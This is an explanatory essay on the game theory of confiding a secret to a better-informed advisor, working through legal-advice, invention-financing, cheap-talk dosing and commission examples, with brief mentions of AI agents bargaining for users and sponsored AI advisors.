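# Telling a secret to a better-informed advisor: when it raises a player's payoff

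## The client, the advisor and the third party

This problem in game theory has three players. The client holds a secret. The advisor knows more than the client about everything else that matters. The third party takes an action that affects the client, and may hear from the advisor first. The client decides whether to tell the advisor the secret, which is called confiding here. Anything the advisor then passes on to the third party is called onward disclosure.

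A client can benefit from telling the advisor a secret, because the advisor can work out what it means and the client cannot. But the advisor may reveal it. Even an advisor who says nothing can harm the client, because the third party may draw conclusions from the silence.

A defendant holds evidence, a lawyer knows how the law will treat it, and a court rules on what it gets to see. *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1990) models this case. A home seller confides in a real-estate agent who knows the local market and talks to buyers. *Seller agent*, a section of Maine's brokerage law, requires the agent to keep confidences that could hurt the sale but forbids the agent to knowingly give buyers false information. In the newest case, the advisor is software. In a December 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan,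 Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), about seventy people told AI agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The agents then bargained without them and closed 186 deals. Erdogan and colleagues point out that a buyer's agent may need to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000, because that ceiling determines when to walk away. A seller's agent who learned the same figure would know how much more to ask.

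### What "better informed" means

The advisor does not know the client's secret but knows what each possible secret would imply. For instance, a pharmacist knows which pairs of drugs are dangerous together and a customer knows which drugs they take at home, but neither can tell alone whether a new prescription is safe.

The client observes s, the advisor observes t, and the outcome depends on both. In Che and Severinov's *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (2017), the parties to a lawsuit may hold evidence (s), while only the lawyers and the judge can observe the legal strength of the case (t). The judge therefore lacks only the evidence. But an investor looking at an invention often knows neither the details of the design nor the state of the market.

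Much of the literature uses a simpler division of roles. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the starting point for most later work on the subject, has a "better-informed Sender" who holds all the private information and a receiver who holds none. Later papers that add an intermediary usually give it no information of its own. The intermediaries in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022) are uninformed, and so is the mediator in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023), who turns the sender's report into a message for the receiver by a rule that the mediator cannot depart from. Below, a neutral mediator is a person or device that has no independent knowledge and no stake in the result, collects reports, and sends messages by a fixed rule that everyone knows. An advisor, by contrast, has independent knowledge and usually wants a particular result.

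### Beliefs and equilibrium

If everyone knows that half the houses on a street are dry and half are damp, that shared starting estimate is the common prior. Each owner also knows the condition of their own house, which is their private information. Most models of advice assume a common prior. This matters because two people who start from different estimates can hear the same statement and still disagree about what to do.

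Bayes' rule is a method for revising the probability of a claim after an observation. The new probability is the share of cases in which the claim is true, among all the cases that would have produced the same observation. Suppose half of all houses are dry, and four in five owners of dry houses have a surveyor's report and show it to buyers, while owners of damp houses hide theirs. Among 100 houses, buyers see a report for 40. The other 60 consist of 10 dry houses and 50 damp ones. A buyer who sees no report should therefore lower the probability that the house is dry from one half to 10 in 60, or one in six, even though nobody has said anything against the house.

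The owners' habits and the buyer's estimate form an equilibrium, which in game theory is a set of strategies and beliefs such that no player gains by deviating alone and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. An owner of a dry house who hid the report would get a lower price, as would an owner of a damp house who showed it. The buyer's estimate of one in six is correct, given what the owners do. An arrangement can be an equilibrium even if two players would both do better by changing course together.

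### Aligned interests

A client and an advisor have aligned interests when they rank all outcomes of the game in the same way. A home seller and a real-estate agent on commission both prefer a high price to a low one, but they can rank combinations of price and sale date differently, because an agent who keeps a few percent of the price gains little from waiting another week. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) compares homes that agents sold for other people with homes that agents sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for about 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer, controlling for a wide range of housing characteristics. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage, as one would expect if they advise clients to sell too soon, though the agents' homes may also have been better in ways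 the data missed.

The degree of alignment also limits how much the sender can convey. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender reports only a range containing the truth. If the players settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are.

### Three ways of speaking

What a message is worth depends on what stands behind it, and there are three cases to keep apart.

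The literature calls evidence "verifiable" or "hard" if it can be withheld but not faked, like the surveyor's report or an unforgeable document in a lawsuit. Such evidence can force people to speak. Suppose a house's repair bill is equally likely to be $0, $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000, and buyers know that every owner has a report. If all owners kept quiet, buyers would deduct the average, $15,000, from their offers. The owners facing bills of $0 and $10,000 would then do better by showing their reports. The two remaining owners have an average bill of $25,000, so the one with the $20,000 bill speaks up as well. Only the owner with the $30,000 bill stays silent, and buyers can infer the amount. This process is called unravelling, and it depends on buyers being sure that the report exists. In the earlier street, some dry houses had no report, so silence lowered the estimate without revealing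 whether a house was dry.

Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked. An owner with no report can still say that the house is dry. Owners of damp houses can say so too, and have reason to, so a sensible buyer ignores the remark. Once buyers ignore it, no owner gains by choosing words more carefully. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and nobody acts on them. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. Whether it also has a more informative one depends on the interests of the speaker and the listener.

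A binding disclosure rule specifies in advance what the speaker will say in each case, and the third party knows the rule. Examples include a law that makes every seller hand over the surveyor's report, and a company policy of never commenting on rumors, provided the company cannot make exceptions. Economists call the ability to bind oneself this way commitment, and they study how best to use it under the name Bayesian persuasion.

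*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with a small numerical game. A defender is strong or weak with equal probability. An attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or none. Either type of defender gets 3 if there is no attack and 2 if the attack is minor. A major attack leaves a strong defender with 0 and a weak one with −10. The attacker prefers not to attack a strong defender, prefers a major attack on a weak one, and chooses a minor attack when unable to tell them apart. Without an advisor, the defender gets 2.

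An AI advisor now joins the game. It observes whether the defender is strong, wants whatever the defender wants, and can publicly prove what it observes. If the defender is strong, the advisor proves it, because this raises the defender's payoff to 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff is −3.5, which is 5.5 lower than without the advisor.

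The defender's payoff falls because the advisor can prove things but cannot promise to stay silent. If the advisor could only make claims without proof, it would want to claim strength in both cases, so the attacker would ignore it and the defender's payoff would return to 2. A binding rule of silence would have the same effect. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the players trust the advisor and share a prior, so the result doesn't depend on distrust or confusion.

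### The inventor, the consultant and the investor

A small numerical example shows most of what can happen when a client confides in an advisor. An inventor has a design of type 0 or type 1, and this type, s, is the secret. The market will adopt only one of the two types, t, and a consultant knows which. All three players know that s and t are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An investor then accepts or rejects the project. If the investor accepts, the payoffs are as follows.

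| Design (s) | Type the market adopts (t) | Probability | Investor gets | Inventor and consultant each get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1 | 1 |

If the investor rejects, everyone gets 0. The inventor and the consultant therefore both want the investor to accept, whatever the design and the market. The investor wants to accept only when s and t match.

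The investor's decision depends only on p, the probability that design and market match. The expected payoff from accepting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2. This is zero when p is 2/3, so the investor accepts when a match is at least twice as likely as a mismatch. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (2014), a study of an advisor who wants an investor to invest as often as possible, uses the same kind of rule, with an investor who goes ahead whenever the expected payoff is not negative. By this convention, the investor accepts when p is exactly 2/3.

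If nobody tells anybody anything, p is 1/2, because two of the four equally likely rows in the table are matches. Accepting is then worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2, so the investor rejects. The inventor and the consultant both get 0, which is the baseline for measuring any gain from confiding.

The inventor gains nothing by going straight to the investor. If the inventor proves that the design is of type 0, the investor can strike out the two rows with s = 1. One of the two remaining rows is a match and the other is not, so p is still 1/2 and the investor still rejects. The same happens if the consultant announces that the market will adopt type 0 while the investor knows nothing of the design. Either fact alone is useless to the investor, however accurate it is, but an investor who has both knows for certain whether there is a match.

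A standard example of this pattern in computer science is the "exclusive or" of two random bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses it to show that a signal with no value by itself can, together with another, bring a decision-maker the maximum payoff. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls such signals informational complements and scores a set of signals by how much it improves an estimate. Either bit alone scores 0, the same as no signal, and the pair scores 1/4. Signals are informational substitutes when the second adds less once one has the first. For example, if two experts have seen the same bit, hearing from the second adds nothing. Likewise, the inventor would gain nothing by confiding in a consultant who had already seen the design.

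The example is deliberately extreme in two respects. First, s and t carry one bit each, so the consultant does not have a greater amount of information. Like the pharmacist, the consultant has the advantage of knowing, for either type of design, whether it will sell. Second, s and t are independent. If inventors had some feel for the market, so that design and market matched 70 percent of the time, accepting would be worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 to the investor, who would accept without hearing from anyone. The inventor would then collect 1 without revealing the secret.

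With even odds, it is an equilibrium for both the inventor and the consultant to stay silent. If only the inventor reveals s to the investor, or only the consultant reveals t, the investor still rejects the project, because accepting would lose 1/2 on average. For the project to go ahead, someone has to know both facts. If the inventor confides in the consultant, that person is the consultant, who gets 1 from acceptance whether or not the design suits the market.

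## Estimating the gain while the third party's response is fixed

How much the inventor gains by confiding in the consultant depends on how the investor responds to what the consultant then says. That response is hard to predict if a wary investor may wonder why the consultant is speaking at all. So suppose first that the investor follows a fixed rule, accepting on proof that the design and market match and rejecting otherwise. Suppose too that the consultant, once told the design, can prove a match whenever there is one.

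If the inventor says nothing, the investor still rejects and the inventor gets 0. If the inventor confides, there is a 1/2 chance that the consultant finds a match and proves it, and the inventor gets 1. Otherwise the consultant has nothing to show, the investor rejects, and the inventor gets 0. Confiding therefore raises the inventor's expected payoff by 1/2.

The figure depends on the investor's rule. If the investor accepted every project the consultant recommended, the inventor would have no reason to confide. The consultant wants the project to go ahead and would recommend it without knowing the design, so the inventor would get 1 anyway.

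### Why confiding cannot lower the payoff

A third party's response is fixed if it depends only on the facts and on what the third party sees (which may be nothing), not on who decided what to show or what the third party thinks their motives were. In that case, a client and an advisor with aligned interests cannot lose by pooling their knowledge, because the advisor can always show the third party what the client would have shown alone, and will choose something else only if it leads to an outcome that both of them like at least as much.

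The proof takes a few lines. Fix the client's secret. Let d stand for something that the client or the advisor can show the third party, including nothing, and let u(d, t) be the client's payoff when they show d and the advisor's knowledge is t. A client acting alone does not know t and has to choose the same d for every possible t. The best such choice, d\*, brings an expected payoff of max_d E[u(d, t)], where E is the average over t, weighted by probability. An advisor who knows the secret can choose a different d for each t, and the expected payoff is then E[max_d u(d, t)]. Since d\* is one of the options whatever t is,

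max_d u(d, t) ≥ u(d\*, t) for every t.

Averaging both sides over t gives

E[max_d u(d, t)] ≥ E[u(d\*, t)] = max_d E[u(d, t)].

The left side is what the client gets by confiding, and the right side is what the client gets alone. The expected value of the best choice is at least the value of the best single choice.

The gain is positive if some other choice beats d\* for at least one t that can occur. It is zero if d\* is best for every t, for example when a court punishes silence so heavily that any lawyer would advise any client to speak. The first inequality holds for each t separately, so clients who have the probabilities wrong misjudge how much they stand to gain but still do not lose by confiding in an advisor who knows t.

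The result depends on all of its assumptions. An advisor with other interests might choose a d that the client likes less than d\*. If the advisor charges a fee, the client benefits only if the gain exceeds it. The third party must also treat advised and unadvised clients alike, and a court that draws inferences from silence may not do so.

A more informative experiment never leaves a single decision-maker worse off, an old result in statistics associated with David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. In games, more information can hurt a player because other players react to it. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which every player still benefits from more information. In these games, once the players have the information, one combination of payoffs is best for all of them. A client and an advisor with identical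 payoffs, facing a fixed response, meet this condition, but the inventor and the investor do not. If both knew the design and the market, the inventor would do best if the investor accepted everything, which gives the inventor 1 and the investor −1/2. The investor would do best by accepting only matches, which gives each of them 1/2.

### A defendant, a lawyer and two sanction rules

Kaplow and Shavell give a small numerical example in their 1990 paper. They write about lawyers but note that the analysis applies to advice from any source about rules that determine payoffs. A defendant has two pieces of evidence, A and B, and can show the tribunal either one, both or neither. A might establish the defendant's whereabouts, and B might name an accomplice. The tribunal applies one of two sanction rules. The lawyer knows which one, but the defendant knows only that rule 1 has a probability of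 0.9 and rule 2 a probability of 0.1. The defendant wants to minimize the expected sanction, and the lawyer's advice is free.

| Evidence shown | Sanction under rule 1 | Sanction under rule 2 | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 2 | 8 | 2.6 |
| B only | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without a lawyer, the defendant's best choice is to show A, with an expected sanction of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. With a lawyer, the defendant shows A if rule 1 applies and B if rule 2 does, so the expected sanction falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. The whole saving of 0.5 comes from the one case in ten where rule 2 applies and the lawyer's advice cuts the sanction from 8 to 3.

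The saving depends on how unsure the defendant is about the rule, and a defendant who was certain of it would save nothing. If the two rules were equally likely, showing A would still be the best choice without a lawyer, with an expected sanction of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. A lawyer would reduce it to 2.5, a saving five times as large as before.

The lawyer in this example never misreads the law. Suppose instead that the lawyer names the correct rule 80 percent of the time, whichever rule applies. Even when this lawyer names rule 2, the defendant should think rule 1 more likely. Rule 1 applies and the lawyer misses it in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all cases, while rule 2 applies and the lawyer spots it in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Rule 1 therefore has a probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent, and showing A remains the better choice. The advice never changes what the defendant does, so it is worth nothing.

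A defendant who followed this lawyer anyway would face an expected sanction of 3.28, worse than the 2.6 available without advice. With these numbers, the defendant should follow the advice only if the lawyer is right at least about 92 percent of the time. The no-loss result extends to fallible advisors, but only if the client or the advisor weighs the advisor's opinion against what the client already had reason to believe.

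Advice also changes what the tribunal learns. With the original numbers, the tribunal sees B instead of A when rule 2 applies. Kaplow and Shavell then change one sanction at a time to show that the amount of evidence can rise or fall.

| Version | Shown without a lawyer | Expected sanction | Shown with a lawyer | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 2.6 | A under rule 1, B under rule 2 | 2.1 |
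| Showing both costs 1 under rule 1 | Both | 1.5 | Both under rule 1, B under rule 2 | 1.2 |
| Showing neither costs 1 under rule 1 | Neither | 1.9 | Neither under rule 1, B under rule 2 | 1.2 |

When showing both A and B loses little under rule 1, a defendant without a lawyer plays safe and shows both, while a lawyer holds A back if rule 2 applies. When silence loses little under rule 1, a defendant without a lawyer says nothing, while a lawyer presents B if rule 2 applies. Kaplow and Shavell add that, for any two sets of evidence a defendant could present, there are beliefs and a true rule under which the defendant would present one set without a lawyer and the other with one. People without advice therefore both reveal facts that hurt them and withhold facts that would help.

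### Who should tell whom

In this example, the defendant can get the same expected sanction of 2.1 without telling the lawyer anything. The lawyer can say which rule applies, and the defendant, who knows the evidence, can choose what to show. The gain comes from one person having both pieces of knowledge, and with aligned interests it can be either person. Likewise, the consultant could give the inventor proof of which type the market will adopt. The inventor could then check it against the design and take any match to the investor, for the same gain of 1/2.

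A client who can get the advisor's knowledge this way doesn't have to reveal the secret and so doesn't risk it spreading. Telling the advisor makes sense when the advisor's knowledge is hard to pass to the client, which can happen for several common reasons.

The advisor may know too much to tell the player all of it. Suppose a defendant may or may not hold each of 20 documents, and the lawyer knows the rule but not which documents exist. The lawyer would have to say what to show for each of the 2^20 possible collections, more than a million, while the defendant can describe the actual collection with 20 yes-or-no answers. The lawyer's list would be shorter if the rule were very simple, but then the defendant would have little need for a lawyer.

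The knowledge may also be tacit, so that the advisor can use it but cannot put it into words. An agent who has sold hundreds of houses may recognize at once that a seller's reason for moving will worry buyers, but be unable to list in advance all the reasons that would. Or the knowledge may be confidential. If the consultant knows which type the market will adopt because a manufacturer disclosed its plans, the consultant may be free to tell the inventor whether to go ahead but not why.

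Clients often do not know which questions to ask. In *A Positive Theory of the Attorney-Client Privilege and the Work Product Doctrine*, Allen, Grady and colleagues (1990) point out that many legal claims, which they call contingent claims, rest on facts that a layperson would take to be damaging. For example, a person who wants to escape a contract because they were too young to make one has to concede that there was an agreement. Similarly, a driver who has hit a pedestrian may think the only defense is to deny running the red light. A lawyer who hears the whole story may see that the pedestrian ran out without looking just after the light changed, and that the driver can honestly admit fault and still defeat the claim. A driver who hid having run the light would never learn of this defense.

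A client who decides alone which facts are relevant can therefore lose much of the gain. The common tactic of asking an advisor a hypothetical question has the same problem, since the question contains only the facts the client thought to include.

Clients also have a reason to leave out the worst part. Allen and colleagues argue that, without legal protection, a client could expect a lawyer to answer truthfully when the other side asked what the client had said. Confiding would make the secret easier for the opponent to find, and the opponent would respond differently than if the client had told no one. Attorney-client privilege, which shields confidential communications made to get legal advice, removes much of this danger. In court, then, the assumption of a fixed response depends partly on a legal rule. A client who confides in a friend or a business consultant usually has no such protection.

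### When the client gains and others lose

These calculations cover only the client's payoff, and a gain to the client may come at someone else's expense. A lawyer who lowers the expected sanction for an act also makes the act more attractive. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1827 that legal advice was socially undesirable for this reason. Kaplow and Shavell conclude only that advice given after the act can harm society, help it or make no difference.

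Another of their examples, with numbers added, shows how. People can do nothing or commit one of two acts, which do harm of 3 and 6. The sanction for each act equals its harm, but people do not know which sanction goes with which act. The court learns which act someone committed only if that person reveals it, and it imposes a sanction of 5 on those who stay silent. Without a lawyer, the average sanction for revealing the act is 4.5, so people prefer revealing it to staying silent. They commit an act only if it is worth more to them than 4.5, the average harm.

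Now suppose that everyone expects to have a lawyer. The lawyer will advise clients to reveal the act that carries a sanction of 3 and to stay silent about the one that carries 6, so the expected sanction falls to (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The lower sanction makes each client better off, but society is worse off because someone to whom an act is worth 4.2 will go ahead, even though the average harm is 4.5.

The court can correct this by raising the sanction for the milder act from 3 to 4. The expected sanction with a lawyer returns to (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, and advice no longer affects who acts. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that such corrections will usually be perfect, because some people know the rules without a lawyer. Here, those people would face a sanction of 4 for an act that does harm of 3. The correction is also unnecessary where sanctions were so high to start with that they deterred useful acts, because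 advice that lowers them then does some good.

The amount of evidence that reaches the court is a poor guide to which case applies. People chose what to do before they heard the advice, so a fuller record doesn't mean that they behaved better. The effect on plaintiffs also matters, because their lawyers help them recover more, which raises the expected sanctions that defendants face. Kaplow and Shavell say that the two effects may or may not cancel out.

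Fischel (1998), in *Lawyers and Confidentiality*, takes a harsher view, concluding that confidentiality rules mainly benefit lawyers rather than their clients or society. The rules let clients get legal advice without exposing what they would rather hide, which makes the advice more valuable and increases the demand for lawyers. One argument is that in lawsuits between two large companies, each side's lawyers interview the same witnesses because neither can see the other's notes, and the clients pay for both rounds.

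This does not contradict the no-loss result, which compares one client's payoff with and without an advisor while everyone else behaves as before. Each company can be right to hire lawyers, given that the other has, and both can still end up poorer than if neither had. Allen and colleagues see more benefit to the public, arguing that clients who learn of an honest defense have less reason to lie, so the privilege should reduce perjury.

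The private and social gains from advice are more likely to agree when the advice comes early. Kaplow and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Advice About Information to Present in Litigation*, find that advice generally improves conduct only if people get it while they are still deciding how to act. Early advice is also worth more to the client, who can use it to choose the act as well as the evidence. People often wait anyway, and Kaplow and Shavell give a sensible reason. Most acts never lead to a court case, so it can be cheaper to pay for advice only if one does.

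The inventor faces the same choice of timing. If the inventor had asked the consultant before settling on a design, the consultant could have named the type the market would adopt, and the inventor could have built it. Every project would then be a match. Under the investor's fixed rule, the inventor and the investor would each get 1 instead of 1/2, and the inventor would not have needed a secret to tell.

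## Checking how closely the advisor's interests match the client's

A client cannot lose by confiding in an advisor if the third party's response is fixed and the advisor ranks outcomes as the client does. Few advisors rank outcomes exactly as their clients do. Even a conscientious doctor may want a patient to take less of a painkiller than the patient would like.

A small difference in interests may not matter. Suppose a competitor pays the consultant k whenever the investor rejects the inventor's project, while the consultant still gets 1 if the investor accepts. If k is below 1, a consultant who knows the design will still prove every match to the investor, and confiding is worth 1/2 to the inventor, as before. If k is above 1, the consultant keeps quiet about every match and confiding is worth nothing. The investor can only accept or reject, so the inventor and the consultant either agree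 completely or disagree completely. When the decision can vary by degree, the gain shrinks gradually as interests diverge, partly because the client starts to slightly distort the truth.

### What a client can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's model covers decisions about how much of something to do. Let the client be a patient whose pain is s, a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The advisor is a doctor who chooses a dose, a. The doctor wants the dose to equal s and loses (a − s)². The patient wants a slightly higher dose, s + b, and loses (a − s − b)². The bias b measures how far apart their interests are. The patient's report is cheap talk, since nobody else can check how much pain the patient feels.

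Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the doctor believes every number. A patient with pain of 0.40 will then say 0.45 and get exactly the dose they want. Once the doctor learns to subtract 0.05, patients will learn to add 0.10, and the numbers will soon become meaningless. Broad words can still work, because a patient who exaggerates has to use the next word up, which may lead to too high a dose.

To find out which words work, divide the scale at cut points 0 = c₀ < c₁ < … < c_N = 1 and let the patient say only which interval contains s. A doctor who hears that s lies between c_{i−1} and c_i does best to prescribe the midpoint. A patient whose pain is exactly c_i must be indifferent between the dose for the interval below and the dose for the interval above, or else patients close to that point would switch words. The patient's ideal dose, c_i + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

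c_i + b = ½ [(c_{i−1} + c_i)/2 + (c_i + c_{i+1})/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives the cut-point rule:

c_{i+1} − c_i = (c_i − c_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. The words for severe pain have to be vaguer because patients are always tempted to exaggerate upward. If the first interval has length w, the N lengths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1, so w = 1/N − 2b(N − 1). Since w must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) < 1, and this condition sets the largest number of words the patient can use. Dean (2017) solves for all the cut points in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. In the notation used here, they are c_i = 2bi² + (1/N − 2bN)i.

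With a bias of 1/20, the condition becomes N(N − 1) < 10, which allows at most three intervals. The cut points are 2/15 and 7/15.

| Pain | What the patient says | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/15 | "Mild" | 1/15 |
| 2/15 to 7/15 | "Moderate" | 3/10 |
| 7/15 to 1 | "Severe" | 11/15 |

A patient with pain of exactly 2/15 would like a dose of 11/60. The doses for "mild" and "moderate" are 4/60 and 18/60, each 7/60 away, so this patient has no reason to prefer either word.

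The doctor's expected loss within an interval is its length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each interval by its length gives [(2/15)³ + (1/3)³ + (8/15)³]/12, or about 0.016. With no message, the doctor would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. *Cheap Talk*, another set of lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that the client's expected loss is always the advisor's plus b², so the patient loses about 0.018 here. A patient who could make a binding promise to report s exactly would lose only b², or 0.0025. Most of the patient's loss therefore comes from being unable to make that promise, and only a small part from the doctor's preference for a lower dose.

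The same calculation for other biases, using the largest possible number of intervals, gives these losses.

| Bias | Intervals | Advisor's loss | Client's loss | Client's loss if bound to tell everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.01 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |

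An equilibrium with two or more intervals exists only if the bias b is below 1/4, so at a bias of 1/4 or more the client's message conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals for a wider class of preferences than squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

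The limit of 1/4 applies to a single statement by the client. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) find in *Straight Talk* that a long conversation in which both sides speak raises payoffs for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.35), so some information can get through beyond a bias of 1/4. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) find in *Noisy talk* that a little random error in transmission also helps at almost every bias.

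Secrets with few possible values are easier to tell honestly. Wolitzky gives an example in which the secret s can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. Not every client will be honest, because a client with s = 0 who claims 1/4 gets an action only 1/16 from their ideal, instead of 3/16. But if the bias were 1/8 or less, claiming the next value up would overshoot the client's ideal by at least as much as honesty falls short of it, so every client could tell the truth.

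### Babbling when interests match

If the bias is zero, a complete and truthful report is an equilibrium. Babbling, in which the doctor prescribes 1/2 to everyone, whatever they say, is also an equilibrium, although both sides would be better off with the truth.

There is some reason to expect the better outcome. Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008, which an equilibrium passes if a client with the lowest possible secret would not gain by being able to prove it. With a bias of 1/20, a patient in no pain wants a dose of 0.05. This patient gets 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 in the equilibrium with two words. Proof would bring the dose down to 0, which is closer to 0.05 than either. In the equilibrium with three words, the patient gets 1/15, or about 0.067, and would not gain from proof, so only this equilibrium passes the test.

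Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) argue that players who keep adjusting to each other's behavior end up, under a standard condition, in an informative equilibrium if more pain never leads to a milder report and a stronger report never leads to a lower dose. This is somewhat reassuring for a client whose advisor has the same goals, but a first conversation with a stranger leaves little time for such learning.

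### How much bias a client should accept

So far the doctor has known nothing that the patient doesn't. Now suppose the right dose is s + t, where t is the extra amount this kind of patient needs beyond what the pain alone calls for. Only the doctor knows t, and t is unrelated to s. The doctor adds t to whatever dose the patient's words suggest, so the cut points and losses do not change.

A patient who chooses the dose alone knows s but has to guess t, so the expected loss is the variance of t. With a bias of 1/20, the expected loss from confiding is 0.018. Confiding is therefore better if the variance of t is above 0.018, which means a standard deviation of more than about 0.14 on a scale where s runs from 0 to 1.

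If the patient is as uncertain about t as the doctor was about s, the variance is 1/12, and the patient should confide if the bias is below about 0.18 and decide alone if it is higher. Between 0.18 and 0.25, the patient could still tell the doctor something useful, but the doctor's different goal would lower the patient's payoff more than the doctor's knowledge would raise it.

The calculation changes if the advisor already has some information about the secret, as when a doctor has a scan showing how bad an injury is. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, finds that a speaker's messages can be less informative when the listener has such information, so a client may reveal less to an advisor who already knows part of the secret.

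### Advisors with hidden motives

In these examples the client knows the size and direction of the bias. A client who doesn't know which way the advisor leans may be able to reveal more. Suppose a financial advisor wants the client to take either 1/4 more risk than suits the client or 1/4 less, with equal probability. If the client knew which, the client could convey nothing and would have an expected loss of 0.146. If the client doesn't know, shading the answer up is as likely to hurt as to help, so the client can tell the exact truth. The advisor then misses the client's ideal by 1/4, and the client loses 1/16, or about 0.063. With squared losses, only the advisor's average lean affects what the client will say.

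Here, a rule forcing the advisor to declare their bias would hurt both of them. The client's loss would rise from 0.063 to 0.146. The advisor's loss would rise from zero to 0.083, because without the rule the advisor would learn the secret in full.

Declaring motives can also reduce how much an advisor tells the client. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic 2022), a seller advises a buyer about a product and commits in advance to a rule for which facts about the product's value to reveal. The buyer knows the rule but may not know how much the seller earns from the sale. The seller's best rule is to reveal good news about products that earn it a lot and bad news about products that earn it little, and to hide much of the rest. This steers buyers toward the profitable products, which requires giving them some information.

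For example, suppose a product is worth 0.16 or 0.64 to the buyer and pays the seller a commission of 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The buyer buys with a probability equal to the square root of the expected value. This probability is 0.8 for a product known to be good, 0.4 for one known to be bad, and about 0.63 for one the buyer knows nothing about.

If the buyer can see the commission, a seller who reveals everything makes a sale 60 percent of the time, and one who reveals nothing does so 63 percent of the time. The seller therefore commits to saying nothing. If the buyer can't see the commission, the seller can do better by revealing that a high-commission product is good or that a low-commission product is bad, and staying silent otherwise. A buyer who hears nothing still expects a value of 0.4 and buys 63 percent of the time. But high-commission products sell about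 72 percent of the time and low-commission ones 52 percent, which raises the seller's average income to 1.33, from 1.26 for saying nothing. The buyer learns the product's true value half the time, and would never learn it if the commission were public.

This result depends on the shape of the buyer's demand. Onuchic finds that transparency makes the seller less informative if each further improvement in expected value raises the chance of a sale by less than the one before, as in the example, and more informative if it raises the chance by more. Transparency also weakens the seller's reason to find out what the product is worth. But if the seller cannot commit to a rule in advance, the seller shares more of what they know when the buyer knows their motive. Most people who ask an adviser about commissions are probably dealing with one who cannot commit, so the question is usually worth asking.

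Knowing how an advisor is paid can be more useful than knowing how much. *Advice by an Informed Intermediary* (Suvorov and Tsybuleva, 2010) studies a broker who has a rough idea of how much a buyer is willing to pay and can tell the seller before the buyer and seller bargain. If the broker earns a fixed fee for each completed sale, the broker can credibly pass on everything by cheap talk. On average the seller and the broker gain, while the buyer may gain or lose. An earlier version (Suvorov and Tsybuleva, 2008) finds that this holds even if the broker knows almost exactly what the buyer would pay. The broker's advice may stop being credible if the broker also has information about the seller, or if brokers compete. So a buyer should not assume that a broker with no stake in the price will keep the buyer's limit secret.

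### Using several imperfect advisors

A client can also look for several advisors whose biases differ. In Wolitzky's simplest case, two advisors know the same fact and there is some reasonable action that both of them would hate. The client asks both and takes that action if their answers disagree. Neither advisor then gains by lying alone, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium. But the client would not detect a lie that both advisors agreed to tell.

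*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who consults AI models from several companies, none of which shares the person's goals. The person and the models each have information the other lacks. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs comes close to the person's own.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies sponsor. Suppose two companies make drugs A and B. The payoff of the model that A's maker sponsors is the patient's health, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes A and minus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes B. For the model that B's maker sponsors, the bonus and penalty are reversed. If B is better for the patient by 0.2, the first model's payoff is still higher when the doctor prescribes A. But the average of the two models' payoffs is exactly the patient's health, which is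 what the doctor cares about.

Each company fixes in advance how its model will converse, and the doctor knows these rules. Suppose any one model could, by itself, lead the doctor to the best prescription. In equilibrium no company gains by switching its model to do this, so each company's payoff is already at least as high as it would be if the doctor always prescribed the best drug. The doctor's payoff is the average of the companies' payoffs, so the same is true for the doctor. In every equilibrium, the doctor therefore does as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

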